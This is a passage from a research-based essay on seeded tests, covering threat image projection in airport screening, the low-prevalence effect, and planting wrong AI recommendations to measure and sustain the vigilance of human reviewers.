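The required number of events doubled in four years at the same airport, even though measurement error fell. The differences between screeners shrank faster than the error did, because the average hit rate rose towards the maximum and left little room for screeners to differ.

Buser and colleagues could not tell why hit rates rose. The screeners may have improved through experience, training or better selection, and they may also have become familiar with the images. An average screener who stayed for all four years would have seen about 1,400 projections from each library. Each library held 250 items at any one time, so the screener would have seen the same gun or bomb four or five times, though from varying angles and in different bags. This repetition makes it plausible that screeners memorised the more striking items, but it does not prove that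 they did.

The recommended remedy is to watch the average hit rate and, when it gets near 90%, replace the images that nearly everybody finds. But if the airport makes the image library harder and leaves the pass mark or bonus threshold unchanged, a screener can fall below it without becoming less careful. An airport could avoid this by comparing screeners within the same period, but then a screener's result depends on how colleagues do.

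### Scores compared with real smuggling attempts

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, because screeners might differ consistently in how well they spot projected images without differing in how well they spot real weapons. The best available check is the *covert test*, in which someone working for the airport or the authorities tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint.

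Auditors regularly tested screeners this way at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study. The researchers matched each test at the X-ray position with the screener's average hit rate on all TIP events in the six months before and after it. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Those with higher TIP scores did better, after allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

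Buser and colleagues report that the odds of passing a test are higher for screeners whose TIP hit rate is one standard deviation higher, by a factor of 1.481 in their text and 1.463 in their table. They also give the number of tests as both 1,184 and 1,194. The calculations below use 1.463, which follows from their estimated coefficient (0.381), and 1,184, the number in their abstract. If a screener with an average TIP hit rate has a 79% chance of passing a given test, one whose hit rate is a standard deviation higher has about an 85% chance, and one whose hit rate is a standard deviation lower has about a 72% chance.

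The relationship was statistically significant (p < .001), but test difficulty mattered much more. Under the study's reference conditions, the estimates imply that an average screener facing a hidden gun would pass about 82% of tests with the lowest difficulty rating and 35% of those with the highest. The quality control team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the results, so some tests may have been rated harder partly because the screener had failed. Even so, how well a weapon is hidden affects detection more than how good the screener is.

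The evidence also comes from a single airport. Because the TIP data included the months after each test, it shows that TIP scores and covert test results are correlated, not that past TIP scores predict future test results. Buser and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) that found a correlation of .31 in one dataset and none in another. Covert tests can also be unreliable. GAO reports that TSA concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its own covert testing programmes were unreliable, with pass rates that were probably too high. TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests independently at 40 airports.

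With 1,184 tests, Buser and colleagues have much more data than earlier studies, and it is reasonable to accept that TIP scores distinguish better screeners from worse ones. The scores are less useful for judging how good any screener is. Hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the fake threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. Covert tests could not replace TIP for scoring individuals, because screeners averaged only about two and a half each in four years.

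### Fakes that look fake

One reason TIP is easier than real screening may be that the software makes mistakes. It puts an item at a random place in a bag without information about the bag's contents, so a bomb can appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 2000, Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* set out an experiment for the US aviation regulator to test whether screeners performed differently on real threats, projected items and complete prepared images.

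In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners about what gave a fake away. None reported clues outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay. Several complained of items in impossible positions, and four said the scene itself was often absurd, for instance a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

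The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, with at least 12 ratings for each image. After correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic because of a technical flaw (24%) or an implausible scene (26%), with some images showing both. In trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and wallets, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when the software had put the threat item in a bag or suitcase. Since screeners seldom see a real bomb, they may have overlooked some flaws, such as a wrong colour.

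Unrealistic images matter if they help screeners. A screener who learns to look for crooked objects would earn a high score and might miss a carefully packed bomb. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 other screeners the same 600 images, with and without the fake item. Each screener judged 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat.

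Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not, perhaps because screeners notice the overlap only after they have spotted the item. Without the odd angles, the researchers estimate, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This small change suggests that screeners mostly search for weapons and not for flaws in the image. The researchers did not add or remove the flaws themselves, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of how image features affect one another.

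Bags with little in them distort the scores more. When the researchers left them out, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The software chooses bags at random, but a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered one. Projecting more items into full bags could reduce the distortion, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against using full bags exclusively, because screeners would learn that trays never contain a fake and would have less reason to look at them.

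Other seeded tests would have the same problem. If an employer plants only certain kinds of mistakes, or plants them only in certain files, the reviewers who score highest may be those who have worked out where to look.

### What the screener learns from "no TIP"

Instant feedback also creates the risk that a screener who presses the button and is told that no projected item is present will conclude that the bag is safe. The message means only that the software did not put the suspicious object there. Buser and colleagues take this concern from earlier work by Schwaninger and do not measure how often it happens.

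The mistake is easy to make because almost every weapon that screeners see on the screen is a fake. Once the software has ruled out a fake, they tend to expect something harmless. The airport in the study guarded against this by requiring a bag search after every such alarm, but the search may be less thorough if the screener has told her colleagues to expect nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP, since a screener who has recently come across a real gun in a bag is more likely to expect another.

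## Whether seeded targets help people find real ones

Threat image projection, which airports use to measure screeners' performance, might also make screeners better at finding real weapons. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so they come to expect harmless bags, and people who expect to find nothing miss more of what is there. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. If the fake images make threats seem more common, screeners could search more carefully.

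### How rarity raises the miss rate

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

CREST, a British centre for security research, describes experiments in which people searched for two targets at once, one much more common than the other. The common target made people more willing to say that something was there, but they still tended to miss the rarer one.

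In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. It placed a short burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback among long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

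The effect seen in laboratory volunteers also appears in newly trained airport screeners, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Hopkin's short Scientific American item, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They were better at detecting the objects in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. Because the fourth set came late, practice may explain part of the gain.

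The effect does not appear in every study. In a medical image task described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rare lesions. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since people made few errors overall.

### Three ways to miss a knife

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people miss rare targets, and each suggests a different benefit from seeding. Suppose a bag contains a knife. The screener may stop searching before she reaches it, because threats are so rare. She may look straight at it but need more evidence than usual before she reports it, which means she is using a stricter *decision criterion*. Or her eyes may go to other objects first, because she has no clear mental picture of a knife to direct them. Psychologists call this direction of the eyes *guidance*. X-ray machines colour dense metal blue and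 organic material orange, and Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain that people can use such colours to find a target quickly. They do so less well when they have to look for several colours at once.

A searcher can appear to do good work because they use a stricter criterion. The first two searchers below are equally good at telling bags with a knife from harmless bags (d′ is about 2.95 for both), but the second uses a stricter criterion.

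| Searcher | Knives missed | False alarms | Total errors if 1% of bags contain a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7% | 7% | 7.0% |
| Strict | 30% | 0.76% | 1.05% |
| Never presses the button | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |

The strict searcher misses four times as many knives but makes far fewer errors overall because most bags are harmless. An employer who pays for accuracy would therefore reward strictness, even though an airport would much rather search a few extra bags than miss a knife.

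Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues also attribute the lasting benefit of Wolfe's bursts to a criterion that stayed looser, so people were more willing to say "target". Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

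Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly every message confirms a correct "nothing there", so people learn how rare targets are. TIP avoids most of this problem because a screener who clears a harmless bag gets no message.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The researchers had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked after a quarter of the displays whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. If so, an occasional fake target might help just by breaking the monotony. But participants reported their own mind wandering, and the researchers did not control when it happened.

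### Seeded letters in the laboratory

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested seeding directly in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. Each student completed a control block of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Another block had the same mix plus 50 displays with feedback. For 50 of the students, all the extra displays contained a T and were scattered at random through the block, raising the share with a T from 10% to 25%. The other students saw the extra displays in a single burst in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T, as in Wolfe's 2007 experiment. For feedback, a red circle marked any T and the display stayed up for three seconds.

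Becker and colleagues counted only the ordinary displays. Students found more of the real Ts when the block included extra displays (p < .001), and scattering them worked as well as showing them in a burst. With or without seeding, students wrongly reported a target in less than 2.2% of displays without a T. They took longer to decide that there was no T when the block was seeded (2.99 seconds against 2.76), which is consistent with a more thorough search.

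The second experiment tested whether the gain spreads to other targets. The 160 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 seeded displays contained each letter.

| Share of seeded displays with this letter | Gain in detecting it in ordinary displays, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
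| 0% | −0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only seeded Ts got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Seeding also reduced the share of displays containing an O from 15 of 150 to 15 of 200.

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched screens of 24 letters. The same letter was the target in 80% of the seeded displays. Seeding raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. About 70% of the improvement came from a drop in misses where students never looked at the target, from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target. Misses after looking straight at the target did not fall reliably. Students looked at about the same number of letters before deciding that no target was there, 16.8 with seeding and 16.5 without. But with seeding, they favoured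 letters that resembled the commonly seeded target for roughly the first 12 glances.

This suggests that guidance, rather than early stopping, was the main reason for the gain, and the eye movements are the best evidence for that. Detection improved more for the commonly seeded letter than for the other one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone does not show that the benefit was selective.

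The fourth experiment tested whether students needed the feedback. Of 81 students, 38 received seeded displays that looked exactly like the ordinary ones and no message afterwards. They still got better at finding the commonly seeded letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making a target seem more frequent. In the two groups together, detection of the commonly seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a gain that may be due to chance.

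Feedback did not reliably increase the gain from seeding (p = .38). Students who received it found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who did not, but both averages include the control block, where nobody received feedback, so the groups may have differed even without it. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who miss a seeded target and are never told cannot learn from it that targets are common. Students without feedback missed about 30% of the seeded targets.

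It is also unclear whether students became better at telling targets from other letters or just readier to say "target". False alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′. If students in the third experiment started with false alarms on 1% of displays without a target, a rise to 1.8%, or about one extra false alarm per person in a block, would explain the whole gain without any improvement in d′. Wolfe's bursts raised false alarms in 2007, and seeding at an airport would probably send some more harmless bags to be searched.

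### From 25% to 3%

The seeded trials in Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the frequency of targets by 15 percentage points, while TIP raises it from almost nothing to about 3%. TIP should therefore have less influence if people respond to the absolute increase, but not if they respond to the ratio of the new frequency to the old.

A searcher who wants to be right as often as possible should take into account how likely a target is. If that searcher had the same ability as the two in the first table, raising the share of targets from 10% to 25% would cut the miss rate from 23% to 13%. Raising it from one bag in 10,000 to 3% would cut the miss rate from 95% to 38%. By this reasoning, TIP could reduce misses more than the laboratory version.

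But real people adjust less than this. The same ideal searcher would miss 53% of targets that appear 1% of the time, while Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%. There is also little evidence on very rare targets. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had a target in 2% to 5% of displays, and within their data the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the difference in frequency. If that held down to zero, TIP's three points would matter little.

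Screeners also have much more time than students in a one-hour session to form expectations about how often targets appear. CREST notes that these expectations build slowly with experience.

The best data on extremely rare targets come from a phone game, Airport Scanner, in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2013) that half of all the bags contained a banned item, so players missed the rare kinds even though they knew banned items were common. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and players had less practice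 with them, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

Results from the game suggest that an airport should consider how often each kind of fake appears, as well as how often any fake does. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software projected an item onto 2.9% of bags from a library of about 250 items. If it chose evenly, each item would appear in about one bag in 8,600, which is far below 0.15%. Bombs made up about 60% of the library, so about 1.7% of bags would show a fake bomb, and 1.2% would show a gun, knife or other item. Which of these frequencies matters depends on whether practice with one bomb helps screeners find a different one.

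### Evidence from airports and clinics

Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others finding that threat detection rose in airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said TIP made their work more engaging. The airport comparison is the most direct field evidence for a benefit, but Becker and colleagues do not say which threats the researchers counted or how airports came to adopt the system. Airports without TIP have no TIP scores, so the comparison must have used some other measure. If airports chose whether to adopt TIP, those that did may also have been improving their training.

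The link between TIP scores and covert tests in Buser and colleagues' study cannot settle the question, because every screener there worked with TIP.

To find out whether projections help screeners find real targets, an airport could switch projections off on randomly chosen days and compare covert test results, but this would take many tests. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied passed 79% of covert tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 84%, that airport would need about 940 tests with projections and 940 without. It ran 1,184 in four years, so the trial would take more than six years.

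*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Double reading is a demanding comparison, and the result does not show that seeding fails to help a single reader. Second readers are expensive, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have given conflicting results on whether they reduce the prevalence effect.

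### Choosing what to seed

An employer who seeds only one kind of error may improve detection of that kind alone. Suppose a bank adds loan applications with misread incomes to its reviewers' work. If reviewers behave like the students, they will look harder at income but no harder at forged documents. Their score on seeded cases would rise, which would falsely reassure the bank about forgeries.

Small differences between seeded and real targets can matter. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had people practise finding knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. Their sensitivity improved, but only because they became better at recognising knives, not at scanning the bags. The Illinois News Bureau reports that the 16 participants lost their advantage when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people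 became better at scanning but not at recognising the target, probably because anyone can recognise a T once they look at it.

A wider range of seeded cases would cover more kinds of error, but each kind would appear less often. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied seeded targets might still help if guns, knives and bombs all make searchers think of weapons in general. Their experiments used simpler targets, and they leave the question open.

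Paying people more to find the kinds of target they neglect may partly offset the effect of those targets' rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between kinds of target. But when rarer targets carried higher rewards, frequency affected search more than reward did.

Seeding and extra pay don't help people find errors that nobody has thought of. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) point out that improvised bombs can take almost any form. They tried teaching novices what harmless objects look like instead. Sixty people practised sorting 196 images into categories. A third of them saw only threats, a third saw only safe items, and a third saw an equal mix. All 60 then judged 168 bags, half of which contained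 a threat that nobody had seen in training.

The group trained on safe items told dangerous bags from safe ones better than the group trained on threats. In bags where at most one safe item was familiar from training, d′ was 1.34 for the safe-item group and 0.81 for the threat group. The equivalent for a reviewer would be practice on many correct, ordinary cases, so that an unfamiliar error stands out. But each group also tended to report the kind of item it had trained on, so the safe-item group was more inclined to call a bag safe. The participants were also novices who saw a threat in half the bags, and screeners who see almost none may not benefit in the same way.

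## Planting wrong recommendations in a reviewer's workload

An employer whose staff review a program's recommendations can plant wrong ones, much as airports plant fake weapons. The employer can use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch and to train reviewers to expect errors. In Yin, Su and Li's scheme, the planted errors also give reviewers a reason to keep reading carefully as the software improves.

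### A bonus for catching planted errors

Yin, Su and Li call the planted cases *sentinel tasks*. For each case, the software independently shows the reviewer a wrong recommendation with probability ρ and the system's actual recommendation otherwise. The reviewer earns a bonus b for each planted error she corrects. She knows ρ and b in advance but not which cases are planted, so she has to decide how carefully to examine a case before she knows whether it can earn her a bonus.

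A little more effort raises her chance of catching an error at the rate q′(e) and raises her costs at the rate c′(e). Only a fraction ρ of cases can pay, and the bonus is worth μ(b) to her, so she works up to the point where

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e).

This condition does not depend on the system's own error rate, p. In the earlier worked example, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, a risk-neutral reviewer chooses e = ρb. If the employer plants errors in 2% of cases and pays 25 for each one caught, she chooses an effort of 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case, whether the system errs on 10% of cases or 0.1%. With accuracy pay, the same effort required an expected payment of 49.75 per case at an error rate of 1%.

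The employer still spends more in bonuses per real error caught as the system improves. At p = 1%, the reviewer corrects a real error about once in 200 cases, so the employer spends about 50 in bonuses for each. At 0.1% it spends about 500. Some employers will decide that this is too much compared with the harm of an error, but it is only twice what the checking costs the reviewer.

Planting errors in 1% of cases and paying 50 for each one caught would produce the same effort, at the same expected cost, as planting them in 2% and paying 25. The employer would need to make half as many planted cases, but a reviewer's monthly pay would depend more on luck. When Yin, Su and Li apply the scheme to data labelling and hold ρ fixed, the best design splits spending equally between bonuses and fixed pay.

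The model assumes away wrongful overrides, and the bonus does not penalise them. When a case has only two possible answers, a real reviewer could therefore override every recommendation unread and collect every bonus. She would earn 0.50 per case, while an honest reviewer keeps 0.125 after the cost of her effort. To prevent this, the employer also has to plant correct recommendations in some cases and penalise overriding them by more than the bonuses are worth.

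Yin, Su and Li tested the scheme on simulated reviewers. They used real data, including a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, and a computer decided at random whether a reviewer caught each error, with the probability that their model assigns. The scheme produced equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on protein data. Those savings assume that people respond to the bonus roughly as the formula predicts. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, but that test did not include reviewers who ignored the bonus altogether.

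Some people may not check more carefully when paid for accuracy, even when errors are common. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and offered some participants a bonus for good performance. The bonus had no consistent effect. Yet participants whose first three suggestions were wrong faced an error rate of at least 30%, so even ordinary accuracy pay should have given them good reason to check.

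The result leaves open whether a bonus for catching planted errors would work, since participants had little time to learn what checking is worth in an online task of ten items. It suggests that employers should try the bonus on a small group before relying on the formula. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more, and predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did.

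### Making errors that look real

An employer can plant an error by altering a recommendation, for instance by moving a box that the software has drawn on an image or changing a word in its text. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the altered recommendations may not resemble the software's own mistakes. Alternatively, the employer can show the reviewer a past case in which the software was wrong and someone corrected it. These are real mistakes, but the employer needs a stock of them. Yin, Su and Li suggest mixing the two methods. An employer who does not control the software can also select cases on which it is likely to fail, although this changes the mix of work that reviewers see.

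Planting past errors has a drawback that Yin, Su and Li do not discuss. The employer can only plant errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch 60% of these, they probably catch a smaller share of the errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones the employer most needs to know about. A reviewer may also remember a case or notice its old date.

Altering a recommendation well is hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, yet the first set was so basic that the systems found nearly all of it. Making the errors harder to find required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the testers removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. The test used AI reviewers, but a person who reads only what is on the page could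 easily miss an omission like that.

For answers on a scale, such as an estimated repair cost, the size of the planted error also matters. A careful reviewer may reasonably accept a figure that is only slightly wrong and lose the bonus, but she can spot a wildly wrong one without reading the file.

Yin, Su and Li argue that recognising a planted error usually requires the very checking that the employer wants. A proofreader who finds a planted mistake has had to read the text, even if the mistake was easy to correct. They also consider reviewers who can partly tell planted cases from ordinary ones. Such a reviewer's effort on a case depends on how likely she thinks it is to be planted, so her estimate replaces ρ in the formula. When that estimate was 0.8ρ for ordinary cases, the scheme did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. If reviewers can always identify the planted cases,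 they have no reason to check anything else.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example can spot some of the planted cases at a glance, perhaps because the altered text is in a slightly different style. She corrects those without effort and looks less hard at everything else, and the employer may not notice.

| Share of planted errors she spots at a glance | Catch rate on planted errors | Catch rate on real errors |
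|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 52% | 40% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 80% | 82% | 10% |

If a reviewer learns to recognise the planted errors, her score and bonuses can go up while her real work gets worse. Reviewers can also tell one another what to look for. A manager who sees scores rise should therefore check whether the planted errors have become recognisable before treating the rise as an improvement.

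### How many planted errors people catch

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored every video without help, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and told the raters only that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its output.

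The researchers dropped the planted errors that a rater could not have checked from the video, which left 26. Raters disagreed with 44% of these and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Dong and colleagues observe that raters often recognised a bad score without changing their own rating. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the raters had already scored the video themselves and could reject the AI's score without changing a sound rating. Raters revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was planted, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score, which is about 11 ratings out of 312. So raters failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but they rarely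 moved their own ratings towards the planted score.

Both figures depend on knowing the right score, which is hard to establish for teaching quality. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and one researcher decided the final scores after seeing the AI's comments. However, the ability to tell planted scores from correct ones was almost the same when the right answer was derived from the raters' own scores in four other ways. The researchers also dropped planted errors where the experts' consensus was unclear, so natural errors may be harder to catch.

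People who don't answer for themselves first can do worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged educational material with help from an AI. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. An employer would be planting errors regularly over weeks of work to raise the catch rate, and none of these experiments tested that.

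### Training with failures

Planted errors could also help before reviewers start work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could also open the gauges and check for themselves. All of them learned in training that the aid might fail, but for half of them it raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults. They had to record every fault, and the experimenter told them afterwards what they had missed.

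A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid gave no output for the tenth and thirteenth faults and a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Had met silent failures in training | Had only heard that failures could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first silent fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Missed the second silent fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |

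A warning alone helped little the first time the aid failed, but the untrained group then learned almost as much from that one real failure as the other group had from training. Training with failures is therefore most valuable when the first real error would do serious harm. The analysis included only 23 students, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair for the last fault, and the proportion was roughly equal in the two groups. Students who avoided the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant gauges during the earlier faults, while those who made it had checked 49%. One in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge needed to disprove it, so getting reviewers to look at the evidence does not guarantee that they use it.

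In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) planted wrong diagnoses in training. Students who saw these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the gauges more often when there was no alarm. Reviewers seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is more pessimistic, concluding that practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The difference between practicing with an aid that works and with one that fails may explain part of the disagreement, but the wrong repairs fit the review's conclusion well. Some doctors still recommend the method. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes that clinicians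 train on simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice.

### Mystery shopping and blind casework

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests covert tests of reviewers in its toolkit for auditing AI. The *Human review* page lists them as "mystery shopping exercises", a retail term for sending people posing as customers to check on service. They appear under "Options to consider", a weaker heading than "Ways to meet our expectations", which includes keeping a log of overrides and the reasons for them.

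The ICO describes an exercise in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this tests whether a reviewer who has already objected will stick to her objection. It would never test someone who approves everything, the kind of reviewer an employer most needs to find. The ICO probably means something closer to a planted wrong recommendation, since the stated purpose is to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

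The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has much more experience with covert tests. Accredited laboratories must give their analysts regular proficiency tests, but the analysts normally know when they are being tested. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said in a press release that this was true of every other crime laboratory in the country, but that analysts in five of its own sections could not tell a test from real casework. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that this required case managers, who stand between the police and the analysts so that an analyst never deals directly with whoever sent the evidence.

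*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory makes a fake shooting case. Staff in a quality division, separate from the examiners, fire guns that belong to colleagues or that the police are about to destroy. They mark each bullet with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner cannot see, to record which gun fired it, and package everything as the police would. Some bullets are badly damaged, and about half of the comparisons involve two guns of the same type, which are harder to tell apart. The laboratory aims for fake cases equal to about 5% of the section's monthly output, or one a month.

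Between December 2015 and June 2021 the examiners completed 51 fake cases. They never matched bullets from different guns or ruled out a match between bullets from the same gun. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, and in 74% of those where the bullets came from different guns. The laboratory counts "inconclusive" as satisfactory when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, as is standard in the field. That is reasonable for firearms, but if an employer copied the rule for loan reviewers, they could pass every test by referring every difficult case to someone else.

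The 51 cases also come to fewer than five for each of the 11 examiners, while airports need about 100 fakes to score one screener even roughly. Two examiners also agree on each result, so the tests check the laboratory's process and not the individual. Even for the process, finding no wrong results in 51 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Tests are easier to produce in other sections of the laboratory. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the laboratory submitted 317 fake blood samples in less than three years, 89 of them without alcohol.

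The firearms examiners had no automated recommendation to override, so the results don't measure automation bias. The laboratory also didn't give the second examiner a planted wrong conclusion from the first, which would be the closest equivalent. Neuman and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased examiners are and what penalties they face. The Houston programme recorded no errors, so its results cannot confirm this.

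### When a planted error escapes

A reviewer who misses a planted error has approved a wrong decision, and if nobody stops it, someone may lose a loan or a job. This risk grows relative to the benefit as the software improves. Suppose the employer plants errors in 200 of 10,000 cases and reviewers catch half, missing 100. If the software errs on 0.1% of the other cases, reviewers who also catch half of those errors will find about five. The scheme would then cause as many wrong decisions as it prevented if one in 20 of the missed planted errors took effect.

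The employer can avoid most of this risk by planting errors only in closed or invented cases, where nobody is waiting for an answer. If the employer uses live cases, the software should replace the reviewer's decision with the known right answer before the decision takes effect, and immediately tell her that the case was a test. Otherwise she might phone an applicant about a document that the planted error falsely listed as missing.

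Fake cases can also contaminate records. The Houston police normally enter cartridge cases into a national database that links shootings, so the laboratory has to copy the packaging used in that process while keeping its fake evidence out of the database. An employer that trains its next system on reviewers' decisions would have to remove the planted cases first. Yin, Su and Li's statistical method does this and gives the remaining cases more weight.

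### Distrust and resentment

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* summarises an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was significantly better than people at the task. Planting errors in 2% of cases makes a system that errs on 0.1% appear to err about 20 times as often as it does. Reviewers who are not told which errors were planted may reasonably start overriding good recommendations.

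Wrongful overrides quickly outnumber correct ones when the software is reliable. If the raters of teaching videos disagreed at the same rates with a system that was wrong on 1% of 10,000 cases, they would object to 44 wrong recommendations and 990 right ones. They would probably object less often to such a system, since the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores the raters saw. Even so, an employer who counts only correct objections would miss the wrongful ones.

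Reviewers may also resent being tested in secret. Yin, Su and Li ask anyone who uses their scheme to pay fair wages, be open about the policy and respect workers' autonomy. The bonus also depends on this openness, because reviewers cannot respond to tests they do not know exist. Dong and colleagues could keep their planted scores secret because they only wanted to measure the catch rate. An employer who wants to raise the catch rate has to tell reviewers about the tests and hide only which cases are planted.

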